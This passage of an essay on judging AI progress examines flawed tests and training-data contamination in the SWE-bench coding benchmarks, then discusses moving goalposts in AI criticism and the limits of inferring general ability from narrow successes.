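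- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description did not mention. One required a function with a particular name, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various other flaws.

All these flaws can make a model look worse than it is, because a correct solution to the stated problem may fail. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and flaws are bound to be common among those, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If none of them were solvable from the description, and there were no other flaws, a perfect engineer could expect to score at most 83.6%. The leading models were already close to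 that score.

OpenAI also found contamination, which instead inflates scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter called "edit_only", which was not mentioned in the problem description. The model's chain of thought included the detail that the parameter had been introduced around version 4.1 of the software. Further checks showed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so from a problem's identification number alone.

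Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, so the two errors do not simply cancel out. When a test requires a name that the task never mentions, a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a better programmer who hasn't seen it would fail. A model that scores 80% could therefore be better or worse than its score suggests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make a company's rivals look better. That is a reason to want outside audits too. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model, and anyone can inspect the examples.

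OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which overstates ability, while others had tests that were too strict.

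Landgrebe and Smith contrast the early score of 23% on this harder test with scores above 70% on the contaminated one, but warn that difficulty explains some of the gap. Scores on the harder test later rose, which weakens the contrast, although the flaws make it uncertain how much of that rise was real.

Other kinds of evidence avoid these problems to different degrees. The answer to an open mathematical problem can't be online before someone finds it, though useful ideas may leak, as the dispute over Navier–Stokes shows. In freelance projects, people judge the finished product, so a correct solution does not fail because a function has the wrong name. Even these measures may become less reliable as developers make them targets. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommend that researchers keep tests private and renew them continually.

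### Moving goalposts

After a machine passes a test, critics often say that the test never mattered. Turing anticipated this reaction when he predicted that describing how a machine did something would not impress people, because they would think the method "rather base" just for being mechanical.

Papert presented Dreyfus with a dilemma about Greenblatt's chess program. Dreyfus could dismiss the program as insignificant because it had not won the world championship. But then he was denying only that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human ability were not deluded. Or he could admit that he had been wrong about chess, but then his way of judging what machines could not do had failed once, and he needed to explain why anyone should trust it for translation or vision.

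Researchers can have good reasons to abandon a test. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must decide what "it" refers to. By 2019 the best systems answered about 90% correctly but still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. It was reasonable to conclude that the test required less common sense than people had thought.

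But probability theory does not allow a critic to count only the failures. In the worked example, a lack of results would have raised belief in the limit from 30% to 45%, so the results had to lower it. The chance of results was 36.5%, and weighting the two possible outcomes by their chances gives back the original belief:

0.365 × 4.1% + 0.635 × 44.9% ≈ 30%.

Anyone who would have cited a machine's failure as support for an impossibility argument must accept its success as evidence against that argument. Writing down the test and the passing mark beforehand makes this harder to avoid. It also makes it harder for optimists to declare that AGI has arrived without saying what they mean by it.

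### From narrow success to general ability

The opposite error is to treat success at one task as a sign of ability at everything. After their early work on logic and chess, Simon and his colleagues wrote that only a "moderate extrapolation" separated existing programs from ones that could prove important theorems and compose good music. At the time, their chess program played legal but poor chess.

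Bar-Hillel explained how researchers in machine translation had made the same mistake. They solved many problems in the first year and came to believe that a working system was close. As Dreyfus quotes him, the solved problems were "many but just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. A count of solved problems is a poor measure of progress if people solve the easy ones first.

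Success at a task is evidence of general intelligence only if a narrow system would probably have failed. Suppose you want to know whether a chess program has general intelligence or is only good at searching through moves. If either kind of program would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, a victory has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change your belief.

Proving famous theorems draws on more kinds of knowledge than playing chess does, but a system could learn to do it from a proof checker and still be narrow. A test of general ability needs tasks that have little in common and that the system was not specifically trained to do.
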